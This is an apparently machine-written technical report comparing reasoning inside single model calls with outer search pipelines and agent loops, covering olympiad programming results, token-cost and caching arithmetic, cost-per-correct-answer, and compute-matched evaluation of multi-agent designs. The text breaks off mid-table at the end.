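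o3 also ran code while it reasoned, and the brute-force check depends on that. In a closed call, o3 could have written both programs, but it would have had to predict their outputs. The set-up was closer to a call with hosted tools, so some of the work that left the pipeline went to a computer that the model could use, and only the decision about what to run moved into the model.

The comparison also wasn't controlled. o3 had much more training than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems was newer than the one tested on CodeForces and was trained on more recent data. That data ended before the 2024 olympiad, and OpenAI also searched it for the contest problems. To isolate the effect of self-checking, OpenAI would have had to run o3 with and without the old pipeline, and with and without the ability to execute code. The paper's comparison can't show whether clustering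 would have raised o3's score of 395.64.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the search used less compute. OpenAI went from 10,000 samples per subtask with o1-ioi to about 1,000 per problem with o3, a reduction of more than 90%, but a sample from o3 may contain a much longer trace than one from o1-ioi.

### GenCluster: the pipeline returns

Within a year of OpenAI's paper, researchers at NVIDIA had built a similar pipeline around a newer reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and run. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) describe their procedure, GenCluster, in which the model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask. They prompted the model only for reasoning and a finished program, so these appear to have been closed calls, with outside software doing all the testing.

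GenCluster took its use of generators, validators and clusters from o1-ioi, though it used 100 test inputs per subtask where OpenAI had used 256. Its method of ranking the clusters was new. It took the program with the longest reasoning trace from each cluster and matched it against programs from ten randomly chosen clusters. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read both programs and picked the better one. GenCluster then submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins first.

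On the problems of the 2025 olympiad, GenCluster scored 446.75 under the 50-submission limit. The gold threshold that year was 438.3. Samadi and colleagues also applied simpler selection rules to the same 5,000 candidates per subtask:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning traces | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agreed most with the other programs' | 314.22 |
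| GenCluster, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

The method in the first row, choosing the longest traces, is close to the rule OpenAI had used for o3. With gpt-oss-120b, it did worse than choosing at random. Trace length did help within a cluster, where replacing the longest-trace program with a random one lowered the score by 40 points. Samadi and colleagues point out that a long trace can come from confusion as well as careful work. Perhaps o3 used its longer traces more productively, or perhaps so many of its programs were good that the rule hardly mattered; OpenAI's results fit either explanation.

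The poor results for large clusters and for agreement have a simpler cause. Taking the most common answer works when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but on olympiad problems, correct programs can be so rare that programs that share the same wrong idea outnumber them.

GenCluster's selection added 147 points to what random submissions would have earned, compared with 57 for o1-ioi's pipeline the year before. The problems and models were different, so the two figures don't show a trend, but both show that selection outside the model can still add many points to a reasoning model's score. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also supports this. It reports a large gap, on the same olympiad's problems, between letting a model choose the best program and choosing by the real scores.

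GenCluster generated 195,000 programs for the olympiad's 39 subtasks, at an average of about 37,000 tokens each. This took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament to choose among the programs took another 7.3 billion.

### GenCorrect: using the judge's scores

GenCorrect, a later NVIDIA procedure, relied less on guessing which programs were good. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built it around feedback from the olympiad's judge, the software that grades submissions. The judge reports how many points each submission earned, and contestants may use this to improve their next attempt.

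GenCorrect works in five rounds. In each, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and software outside the model discards those that don't compile. The software then picks ten programs whose code differs as much as possible and submits them, so the five rounds use up the 50 submissions. The prompt for the next round includes several earlier programs, their scores, the best result so far on every subtask, and an instruction to concentrate on one subtask that still has points to win. GenCorrect is therefore a fixed workflow, although the model decides which subtask to attempt.

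Ficek and colleagues used it with two models that they had trained on programming problems. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The training data included examples in which another model improved an earlier solution, so training had prepared the models for the outer procedure.

On the 2025 problems, Nano-CC scored 291 with one sample, 361 after the first round of GenCorrect and 468 after the fifth. Ultra-CC, the larger model, scored 304, 344 and 502 at the same stages. It was slightly behind after the first round but gained more from the judge's reports.

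Ficek and colleagues also calculated what 200 samples would score if contestants could submit all of them. Nano-CC would have reached 461 and Ultra-CC 505, nearly the same as with GenCorrect. With feedback, 50 submissions did about as well as 200 without it, though the model had to write 1,000 programs per problem.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar approach for another NVIDIA model, with up to 50 rounds per subtask, 40 programs in each round, and the judge's earlier verdicts in the prompt. The table below compares these results with the same models' single-sample scores, all on the 2025 problems.

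| Procedure and model | Programs written | One sample | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster, gpt-oss-120b | 5,000 per subtask | 244 | 447 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | up to 2,000 per subtask | 223 | 439 |
| GenCorrect, Nano-CC | 1,000 per problem | 291 | 468 |
| GenCorrect, Ultra-CC | 1,000 per problem | 304 | 502 |

Ficek and colleagues measured all four one-sample scores with their own software, so the first two rows combine results from different papers. Even so, the outer procedures added about 180 to 215 points to models that already reasoned at length in every call. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a score of 507.66 with up to 5,000 programs.

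GenCorrect needed only 6,000 programs for the whole olympiad, about 3% of GenCluster's 195,000. Ficek and colleagues credit part of the reduction to giving the model all the subtasks at once, as OpenAI had done with o3. The judge's scores probably explain much of the rest, since they give the model information about the hidden tests that it could not have worked out by reasoning more.

### The 2026 olympiad

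In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a special version of Ultra-CC during the olympiad, before the problems were public. It had the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access, and it scored 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12 and the best human score was 498.27, a figure that People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also gives. As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had previously outscored every human contestant on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it. The system also had far more computing power than the contestants, using up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

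For this run, the researchers expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and chose ten by running them all on generated test inputs, much as o1-ioi's pipeline had done two years earlier. The extra selection may not have helped. In five runs after the contest, the ordinary version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score was well within that range.

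The team also compressed the model to make it run 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its one-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. They judged that, with a fixed number of chips and hours, many calls to a weaker model would score more points than fewer calls to a better one.

### OpenAI's lighter scaffolds

OpenAI's own contest entries since o3 have instead moved towards less machinery around the model. Its system scored 533.29 points at the 2025 olympiad, placing sixth against the human field. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*, OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models that it had not trained for the contest. A light scaffold, made up of another model and a basic heuristic, chose the submissions. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that by the next year the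 model alone could outperform any scaffold the team could build.

The best evidence for his view came a month later, at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that the reasoning system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the remaining one on the ninth attempt. If correct programs are that common, a ranking procedure can add little. But the system was an ensemble that included GPT-5 and an experimental model, so it was more than one call to one model. Samadi and colleagues add that OpenAI disclosed few details of its method.

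In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan. It solved all five problems, although two took it hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small harness to scale test-time compute. So a year after Brown's forecast, OpenAI still found a harness worth using on hard problems. Testing the forecast would require the same model to compete with and without the harness.

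## How to count the cost of search inside and outside the model

The number of model calls is a poor measure of a search's cost, because a reasoning model can write more in a single call than an agent loop writes in twenty calls.

### One call against twenty

Providers charge by the token. Output costs more than input (five times as much on the price list in Anthropic's *Pricing*), and reasoning tokens count as output. A closed call therefore costs

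cost = p_in × prompt + p_out × (reasoning + answer),

where p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token.

A loop also pays for rereading its history at every step. Say the prompt is P tokens long, and in each of N steps the model writes w tokens and gets r tokens back from a tool. Step k then has P + (k − 1)(w + r) tokens of input, and the whole run has

total input = N × P + (w + r) × N(N − 1)/2.

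The last term grows with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin described for Codex.

If input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million, a closed call with a 5,000-token prompt, 30,000 reasoning tokens and a 1,000-token answer costs $0.01 for input and $0.31 for output, or $0.32 in total. A loop might start with the same prompt and run for 20 steps, with the model writing 1,000 tokens and receiving 1,000 in each step. Its input grows from 5,000 tokens in the first step to 43,000 in the last, for a total of 480,000. The loop costs $0.96 for input and $0.20 for output, or $1.16 in total.

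Most of those 480,000 tokens are text that the model has already processed. Providers can reuse that computation, as OpenAI does for Codex, and charge less for it. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider stores the intermediate numbers computed for each token of the prompt and can reuse them only if the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this caching can reduce the price of the repeated part to about a tenth.

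With the discount, the cost of a loop is

cost = p_in × new input + p_cache × cached input + p_out × output,

with each quantity summed over all the calls in a run. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) uses this formula to price its agents. In the example, the new input is the 5,000-token prompt plus 2,000 tokens before each of the other 19 steps, or 43,000 tokens. The remaining 437,000 are cached. At $0.20 per million for cached input, the loop costs $0.086 + $0.087 + $0.20, or about $0.37.

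| Measure | Closed call | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens written | 31,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens read and written | 36,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost without caching | $0.32 | $1.16 |
| Cost with caching | $0.32 | $0.37 |

The loop's total is 20, 14 or 3.6 times the closed call's, about a sixth more, or a third less, depending on what one counts. Even in dollars, the ranking can change. The closed call would cost as much as the cached loop if its reasoning trace ran to about 35,000 tokens instead of 30,000, and the programs in GenCluster averaged 37,000. With 40 steps instead of 20, the cached loop would cost $0.90, which is 2.4 times as much, because the caching discount shrinks the squared term without removing it.

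Which option costs more also depends on token prices. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that changing the ratio of input price to output price can reverse the cost ranking of two tasks. In the example without caching, output would have to cost about 43 times as much as input before the closed call cost more. Caching makes this threshold much lower.

The assumed prices are Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also adds 25% to the input price for text it caches for five minutes, which would raise the cost of the loop to $0.39. Its newer models have larger discounts for cached input, which costs 5% of the normal input price on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, the loop's extra cost would nearly disappear, since the same token counts would cost $1.28 for the closed call and $1.32 for the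 loop, including the storage charge.

### What loops cost in practice

A loop gets the discount only if its prompts begin with identical text. A changing timestamp near the top makes the provider reprocess everything after it, and stored text expires after five minutes to 24 hours. Lumer and colleagues measured the savings on agents that searched the web to answer research questions, and prevented caching in the comparison runs by starting each prompt with a new random identifier. Caching reduced the cost by about 80% with GPT-5.2 and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 68% saving in the example is realistic. But most of their savings came from a fixed 10,000-token set of instructions, and an agent with short instructions and a long history might save a different amount.

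Measured costs can divide very differently between reading and writing. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) made 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software repair tasks. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, close to the 4% and 54% in the invented loop. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much longer sessions with GPT-6 Astra in simulated environments. In one group of tests, the model read an average of 12.7 million tokens per scenario, 99% of them cached, and wrote only 62,000. Each scenario cost an average of $17.13, including $12.59 for rereading cached text at a tenth of the normal price. Without caching, it would have cost about $130.

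A model's reasoning adds to the input of later steps only if the scaffold sends it back, as Wani, Dholakia and Ellison point out in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). If the provider hides the trace and drops it after each step, the customer pays for it once. *AgenticVBench* (2026) counts five kinds of tokens separately: new input, cached input, input written to the cache, visible output and reasoning output. Tools can cost money too. Anthropic charges one cent per web search, so a search in every step would add $0.20 to the $0.37 loop, not counting the tokens in the results.

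### Cost per correct answer

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt, C, by its probability of success, s:

cost-of-pass = C / s.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, a customer needs 1/s attempts on average to get one correct answer. An attempt that costs $0.32 and succeeds half the time therefore gives a cost-of-pass of $0.64. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

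In the invented repair task from the start of the report, a loop repaired 80% of broken programs. With caching, it would cost $0.37 / 0.80, or $0.47 per repaired program. A closed call that repairs 75% is cheaper, at $0.43 per repair. One that repairs 60% costs $0.53, which is more than the loop. The two cost the same when the closed call's success rate is about 69%. Without caching, the loop would cost $1.45 per repair, and the closed call would remain cheaper until its success rate fell to 22%.

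This calculation treats every program as equally hard. A success rate of 60% might mean that each program has a 60% chance of being repaired on every attempt, or that the model always repairs 60 of them and never repairs the other 40, however many times it retries. The average of $0.53 per repair doesn't reflect this difference. Erol and colleagues account for it by calculating the cost of each problem separately. They also include the option of hiring a human expert, which limits the cost of problems that no model can solve. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct.

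Erol and colleagues put the expected cost per 2024 AIME problem, with an expert available, at $14.01 for GPT-4o and $2.85 for o1. The reasoning model cost more per token but saved much more by reducing the need for the expert. On adding two-digit numbers, where almost any model succeeds, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as a small Llama model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the dollar figures are out of date, but reasoning models should still save money on hard tasks and not on easy ones.

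They also tested two simple outer procedures around models that weren't trained to reason at length. Such procedures can raise a model's score without lowering the cost per correct answer. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers didn't reduce the lowest available cost per correct answer on any of the six sets of tasks. Having a model criticise and revise its answer reduced it by 25% on one set of science questions and by 7% on a test of social bias, but not on the other four.

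### Which baseline can support a gain

When a more elaborate system gets a higher score, the elaborate part may have had little to do with it. It may simply have used more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a preprint from November, sets out rules for telling these explanations apart. PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. It deals with multi-agent systems, in which several model instances read one another's output, and it records six resources for each system:

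- reasoning tokens
- total tokens, input and output
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent samples
- uses of external tools and checkers

PACE never adds the six resources together, because there is no natural way to convert, for example, seconds into tool calls. No two designs will match on all six, so before looking at any results, the evaluator has to declare which resources the comparison will match.

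A comparison supports a claimed gain if the system outscores a simpler baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. It refutes the claim if the baseline scores at least as well while using no more of any declared resource. In both cases, the difference in resources can't explain the result. Any other outcome leaves the question open.

In the repair example, suppose the cached loop scores 80% and the closed call 75%. If the evaluator declared reasoning tokens as the resource to compare, the result supports a gain for the loop, which used at most 20,000 tokens to the closed call's 30,000. If the evaluator declared money, the result doesn't show whether the loop is better at equal spending, because the closed call spent less. An evaluator who picked the resource after seeing the scores could choose either conclusion. Even a supported gain holds only against the baseline tested,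 and another way of using the same resources might still beat the loop.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the rule with results from Choi and colleagues on debate, a procedure in which several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670 and a debate among five instances scored 0.715. That looks like a gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over five answers scored 0.747. The vote used the answers that the five instances had given before they debated, so it cost strictly less than the debate and still beat it. In the notation of *PACE*, with figures that come from unrounded scores,

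0.045 = 0.076 − 0.031.

Sampling five times instead of once added 7.6 points, and the debate then lost 3.1 of them.

*PACE* audits nine published studies using the same reasoning. Five of them reported both a greedy baseline, in which the model answers once and always picks its most probable next token, and a sampled baseline, which combines several separate answers. Those five studies contain 318 comparisons of a multi-agent system with both baselines. The multi-agent system beat the greedy baseline in 123 of them, but in 53 of those the gain disappeared against the sampled baseline.

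Of the 123 gains, 53 (43%) disappeared, but this doesn't show that extra samples explain 43% of the gains from multi-agent systems. Only 15 of the 53 were larger than chance could easily produce, so most of the other 38 may have been noise. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says that the studies aren't a random sample of the field. The other 70 gains survived, but a comparison can't establish a gain if the sampled baseline used fewer tokens than the multi-agent system.

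The audit also provides only indirect evidence about agent loops. PACE treats a single agent that works through many calls as a baseline, because it reads only its own earlier output. The 53 lost gains are therefore evidence against adding more agents, but they provide little evidence about the effect of giving one agent a test to run.

A smaller experiment in *PACE* gives another reason not to measure compute by the number of calls. Five instances of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated for three rounds, making 15 calls in total. Because they reread one another's messages, they used as many tokens as about 22 separate samples. A vote over 16 samples scored 0.581 with 13,982 tokens, while the debate scored 0.567 with 19,571. The difference in score is well within the margin of error, so the extra tokens produced no measurable improvement.

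Some gains remain even when the baseline makes as many calls. *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026) compares a multi-agent system with single-model procedures that made at least as many calls to the same small model. Those procedures improved on a single pass by about 1% at most, while the multi-agent system improved on it by 7.4% before any extra training. The number of calls can't explain that difference, but the system also retrieved additional information, which may have contributed to it.

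The answer can also depend on the size of the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but at large budgets they gained no more from each tenfold increase than independent sampling would have. An agent's lead over independent sampling may therefore grow at one budget and shrink at another, so measuring the gap at a single budget can mislead even if both methods use the same number of tokens.

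### Four scores instead of two

Suppose the gap between loops and closed calls has shrunk since reasoning models arrived. One explanation is that the model now does within a call what the loop used to make it do. Testing this takes four scores on the same tasks:

| | Closed call | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | B | LB |
| Reasoning model | R | LR |

The old gap is LB − B and the new one is LR − R. It also helps to split the whole improvement, from an ordinary model in one call to a reasoning model in a loop:

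LR − B = (R − B) + (LR − R).

R − B is the gain from reasoning within a closed call, and LR − R is the further gain from the loop. In the repair example, B = 60, LB = 80, R = 75 and LR = 80, so the loop's gain falls from 20 points (LB − B) to 5 (LR − R). The total improvement from B to LR is 20 points, with 15 from reasoning and 5 from the loop.

Rearranging the four scores gives a more useful equation:

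(LB − B) − (LR − R) = (R − B) − (LR − LB).

Reasoning narrows the gap by the difference between its gain for closed calls and its gain for loops. In the example, it adds 15 points to a closed call and nothing to a loop. We would expect this if the search has moved from the loop into the model, because a model gains little from learning to check its work if the loop already made it do so.

Scores alone can't separate a search that moved from one that became cheaper, since both would bring R close to LB. Token counts can help:

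| Explanation | Scores | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The search moved inside | R approaches LB, and LR stays near LB | R uses about as many output tokens as LB did |
| The search became cheaper | R approaches LB, and LR stays near LB | R uses far fewer output tokens than LB did |
| The model improved in general | R and LR both rise, and the gap changes little | Traces need not get longer |

If the closed call in the example reached 75% with its 30,000 reasoning tokens, it wrote more than the 20,000-token loop, so the search moved inside the model without getting shorter. If it reached 75% with 3,000 reasoning tokens, it would cost $0.05, and the search would have become cheaper. If search has moved inside the model, the reasoning model's own loop should also need fewer steps than the ordinary model's loop, because each step now covers work that used to take several.

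The comparison should measure cost in tokens as well as dollars, because a provider can change its prices without changing the search. For example, a larger discount for cached text would make every loop cheaper and widen the measured gap at a fixed dollar budget.

These comparisons don't prove a cause, because the equations hold for any four numbers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the same warning about the split between sampling and debate. A reasoning model usually differs from the ordinary one in its training data and perhaps its size, so R − B can reflect better knowledge of programming as well as more search. The scaffold may also have suited the ordinary model but hindered the reasoning model, which would lower LR and make the gap look smaller than it is. Scores near the maximum shrink the gap too, since a loop can add up to 40 points if B is 60 but only 5 if R is 95.

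The comparison is also noisy, because it combines the chance errors of four scores. With a different set of 100 tasks in each cell, the 15-point fall in the example has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of nearly 9 points, so many researchers wouldn't count it as reliable. Running the same tasks in all four cells would help, as would using more tasks.

Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. Users can switch reasoning on and off in some models, and Wani and colleagues regard comparing the two settings as controlled when both use the same trained model. They don't say the same of paired models sold under one family name, which may differ in other ways. A researcher could also cap the trace at several lengths and check whether the benefit of the loop returns as the trace gets shorter. If it does, the model was probably doing some of what the loop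 does within its trace. Any benefit the loop still has with long traces may come from things a trace can't supply, such as the result of running a test.

### The price of a finished task

Reasoning accounts for most of the cost of a typical single call to a reasoning model. Wani and colleagues compared 151 runs on seven benchmarks, using prices from late May 2026 and token counts mostly from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In the median run with reasoning on, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost, close to the 94% in the invented closed call.

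More reasoning often added little accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, moving GPT-5.5 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest raised reasoning's share of the cost from 77% to 86% and accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro to its maximum setting lowered its score on the same questions by 1.7 points, but raised its score on a harder exam by 2.4 points. Reasoning helped most on tasks such as competition mathematics, where each step depends on the one before, and least on tasks that mainly test whether the model knows a fact.

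Loops multiply this cost because the model can reason at every step. In Smékal's tests, the average repair attempt cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum effort. The model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so extra thinking could barely improve accuracy on them. On such tasks, the cost per correct answer rises almost as fast as the cost per attempt. Costs also vary between identical runs. Smékal found a typical spread of about a third in either direction, and cites earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which repeated runs differed by up to a factor of 30. A single run of each design therefore can't reliably show which one costs less.

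The listed price of a token is therefore a weak guide to the price of a task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which Chen and colleagues made 336 comparisons between models on particular tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

A fall in the price per token also doesn't always make a task cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 10% to 59%, and it shows no fall during the first seven months of 2026. If the price falls by 40% in a year but a task needs two-thirds more tokens, the customer pays the same as before.

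Zhu's data don't show whether the price of completing a task at a given level of quality has fallen, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of the cheapest way to complete tasks, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's series include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options, too few to test that figure. If the figure is roughly right, search has become much cheaper for customers who keep switching to the best available option, but it wouldn't show how much of the saving came from shorter searches and how much from cheaper tokens.

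## One long reasoning trace against several calls on the same budget

If several model calls beat one only because they use more tokens, their advantage should disappear when both get the same number. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts. An invented example is the founding year of the university that a film's director attended. They used questions from the FRAMES collection and only the four-step questions from MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

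Every design had the same budget of reasoning tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. A single call could spend all of it on one trace, while five multi-agent designs had to divide it:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, workers do them in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** workers handle separate parts of the question at the same time.
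- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each get the whole question.
- **Debate:** two model instances answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several instances answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The models had no external tools, and the published prompts contain the question but no documents. The experiment therefore compares one closed call with fixed workflows made of closed calls. These workflows are not agent loops, because the model instances reason about a fixed text without acting on anything or receiving new information from outside.

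The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both collections. The "longer thinking" version is a single call with an added instruction to first consider several interpretations of the question.

| Design | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.427 | 0.426 |
| One call, longer thinking | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.424 |
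| Sequential | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| Subtask-parallel | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Parallel roles | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.423 |
| Debate | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Ensemble | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, the single call did worse than every multi-agent design except the ensemble. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because no design can produce a useful trace in so few tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single call had the highest average. They consider the sequential design its closest equivalent because it also works through the question in order, but that design stayed about four points behind at the larger budgets. Parallel roles, debate and the ensemble had nearly caught up with the single call by 10,000 tokens.

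### Tokens actually used

The budgets were only upper limits, and models often stopped far below them. With a limit of 10,000, the distilled Llama model got these results on MuSiQue:

| Design | Score | 95% confidence interval | Reasoning tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.417 | 0.402–0.429 | 724 |
| Sequential | 0.327 | 0.320–0.351 | 1,124 |
| Subtask-parallel | 0.319 | 0.309–0.340 | 1,556 |
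| Parallel roles | 0.354 | 0.341–0.367 | 2,799 |
| Debate | 0.360 | 0.341–0.368 | 2,506 |
| Ensemble | 0.330 | 0.327–0.337 | 3,267 |

The single call scored highest with the least reasoning, which under the rule in *PACE* refutes any claimed gain for the other five designs on this model and task. Qwen3's scores on FRAMES were closer. The single call scored 0.263 with 1,307 tokens, and the ensemble matched it with 5,571. Parallel roles scored 0.271 with 4,850 tokens, but that 0.008 lead is well within the margin of error.

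Tran and Kiela claim that above 100 tokens the single call is always the best design or statistically tied with the best. That holds for the two open models but not quite for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the sequential design scored 0.660 (interval 0.640–0.706) and the single call 0.600 (0.578–0.608). On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, debate scored 0.458 and the single call 0.428. The interval for that debate score runs from 0.461 to 0.477, which excludes the score itself. A few other intervals have the same fault, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

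More reasoning couldn't help with many of these questions. With 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 714 of 1,175 questions under both the single call and the sequential design. The correct answer appeared in only about 3% of those traces, so the model probably didn't know the facts.

Only the single call was right on another 124 questions, and only the sequential design was right on 72. Always picking the better of the two answers would get 39% right, compared with 33% for the single call. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single call stopped too early. It also drifted from the question more often. In 23 of the cases it lost, it found the right answer but left it out of the final reply.

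### Requested and actual thinking on Gemini 2.5

Researchers can count an open model's reasoning tokens and cut the trace off at the limit, but Tran and Kiela could only request a budget from Gemini. Google's documentation describes this setting as a guide rather than a hard limit, and its minimum and maximum depend on the model.

The difference was largest at the smallest budget. With 100 tokens requested from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, Google's interface reported an average of 84 for the single call, 281 for the sequential design and 406 for the ensemble. With 500 requested, the ensemble's average was still only 408. A minimum number of tokens per call would explain this pattern, because a design with several calls would use that minimum several times.

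This accounts for much of the sequential design's advantage at 100 tokens. Its average lead was about 13 points on the two Gemini models but only 2 points on the open models, where the limit actually held.

The reported token counts also don't match the reasoning that users can see. With a request of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the interface reported 1,687 for a single call to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the visible reasoning was about 359 tokens long, almost the same as with a request of 1,000. Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported count includes internal steps that the interface doesn't display. If the visible text is a summary, as it is with OpenAI's models, its length is a poor measure of how much reasoning the model did.

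They therefore compared designs by requested budget, the only quantity they could control. A customer can learn from this comparison which design works better at a given setting, but not which works better with a given amount of computation. The wording of the prompt also matters. At the same requested budget of 10,000, the "longer thinking" instruction raised Flash's score on MuSiQue from 0.338 to 0.369, while the reported tokens rose from 1,687 to 3,000.

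### The information argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single call to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single model (the question and all the reasoning so far), and M the messages that agents pass to one another. Because the agents make the messages from the context, M = g(C). A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

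I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting or summarising a text can't add information about the answer, but it can lose some. If a worker finds two directors with the same name and passes on only the name, the next worker can't tell which one is meant.

The same reasoning applies to error rates. Anyone who has C can write the messages M and then answer as the next agent would, so the best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M.

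The inequality is correct, but real models can't always use all the information they are given. In the game of 24, the four numbers determine every solution, yet a model may still fail to find one. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to find an answer, which longer traces and extra calls provide.

The theorem also compares messages only with the context they came from, so it doesn't rule out that several agents may write different and better reasoning than one model would have. The loss may also be small, since each worker in the sequential design gets the original question and the earlier workers' outputs, and lacks only their reasoning.

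The argument weakens further when a model uses a long context badly, because a short, clean message may then be more useful than the full text. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing the context C with a degraded version. The theorem then no longer favors the single call, because the messages may preserve information that the degraded context has lost.

One experiment used Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a budget of 1,000 tokens. After the model wrote its reasoning and before it answered, software deleted some of the text, masked it, replaced it with random tokens or inserted irrelevant sentences. With undamaged reasoning, the single call scored 0.260 and the sequential design scored 0.229.

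| Damage to the reasoning | One call | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 0.243 | 0.217 |
| 50% replaced with random tokens | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 70% masked | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| 70% deleted | 0.229 | 0.215 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences inserted | 0.256 | 0.233 |

Tran and Kiela conclude that a structured series of steps copes better with corrupted context. A simpler possibility is that heavy damage removed the benefit of reasoning, since the scores at 70% replacement (0.200 and 0.225) are almost the same as those with a 100-token budget (0.200 and 0.220). The sequential design would then still have its workers' written outputs, which the software didn't damage. The experiment also included no long documents, so it is only weak evidence about how models handle them.

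### The same workflows with reasoning switched on

Li and colleagues report the four scores needed to check whether reasoning replaces an outer procedure, though they tested fixed workflows instead of loops. They ran Pangu-7B, a small open model, with its thinking mode off and on. The table gives the percentage correct on programming problems (HumanEval), arithmetic with awkward numbers (GSM-Hard) and school science (ARC-Challenge).

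| Benchmark and workflow | Off, one call | Off, workflow | On, one call | On, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Reflection | 84.2 | 89.0 | 95.7 | 91.5 |
| GSM-Hard, Plan-and-Execute | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
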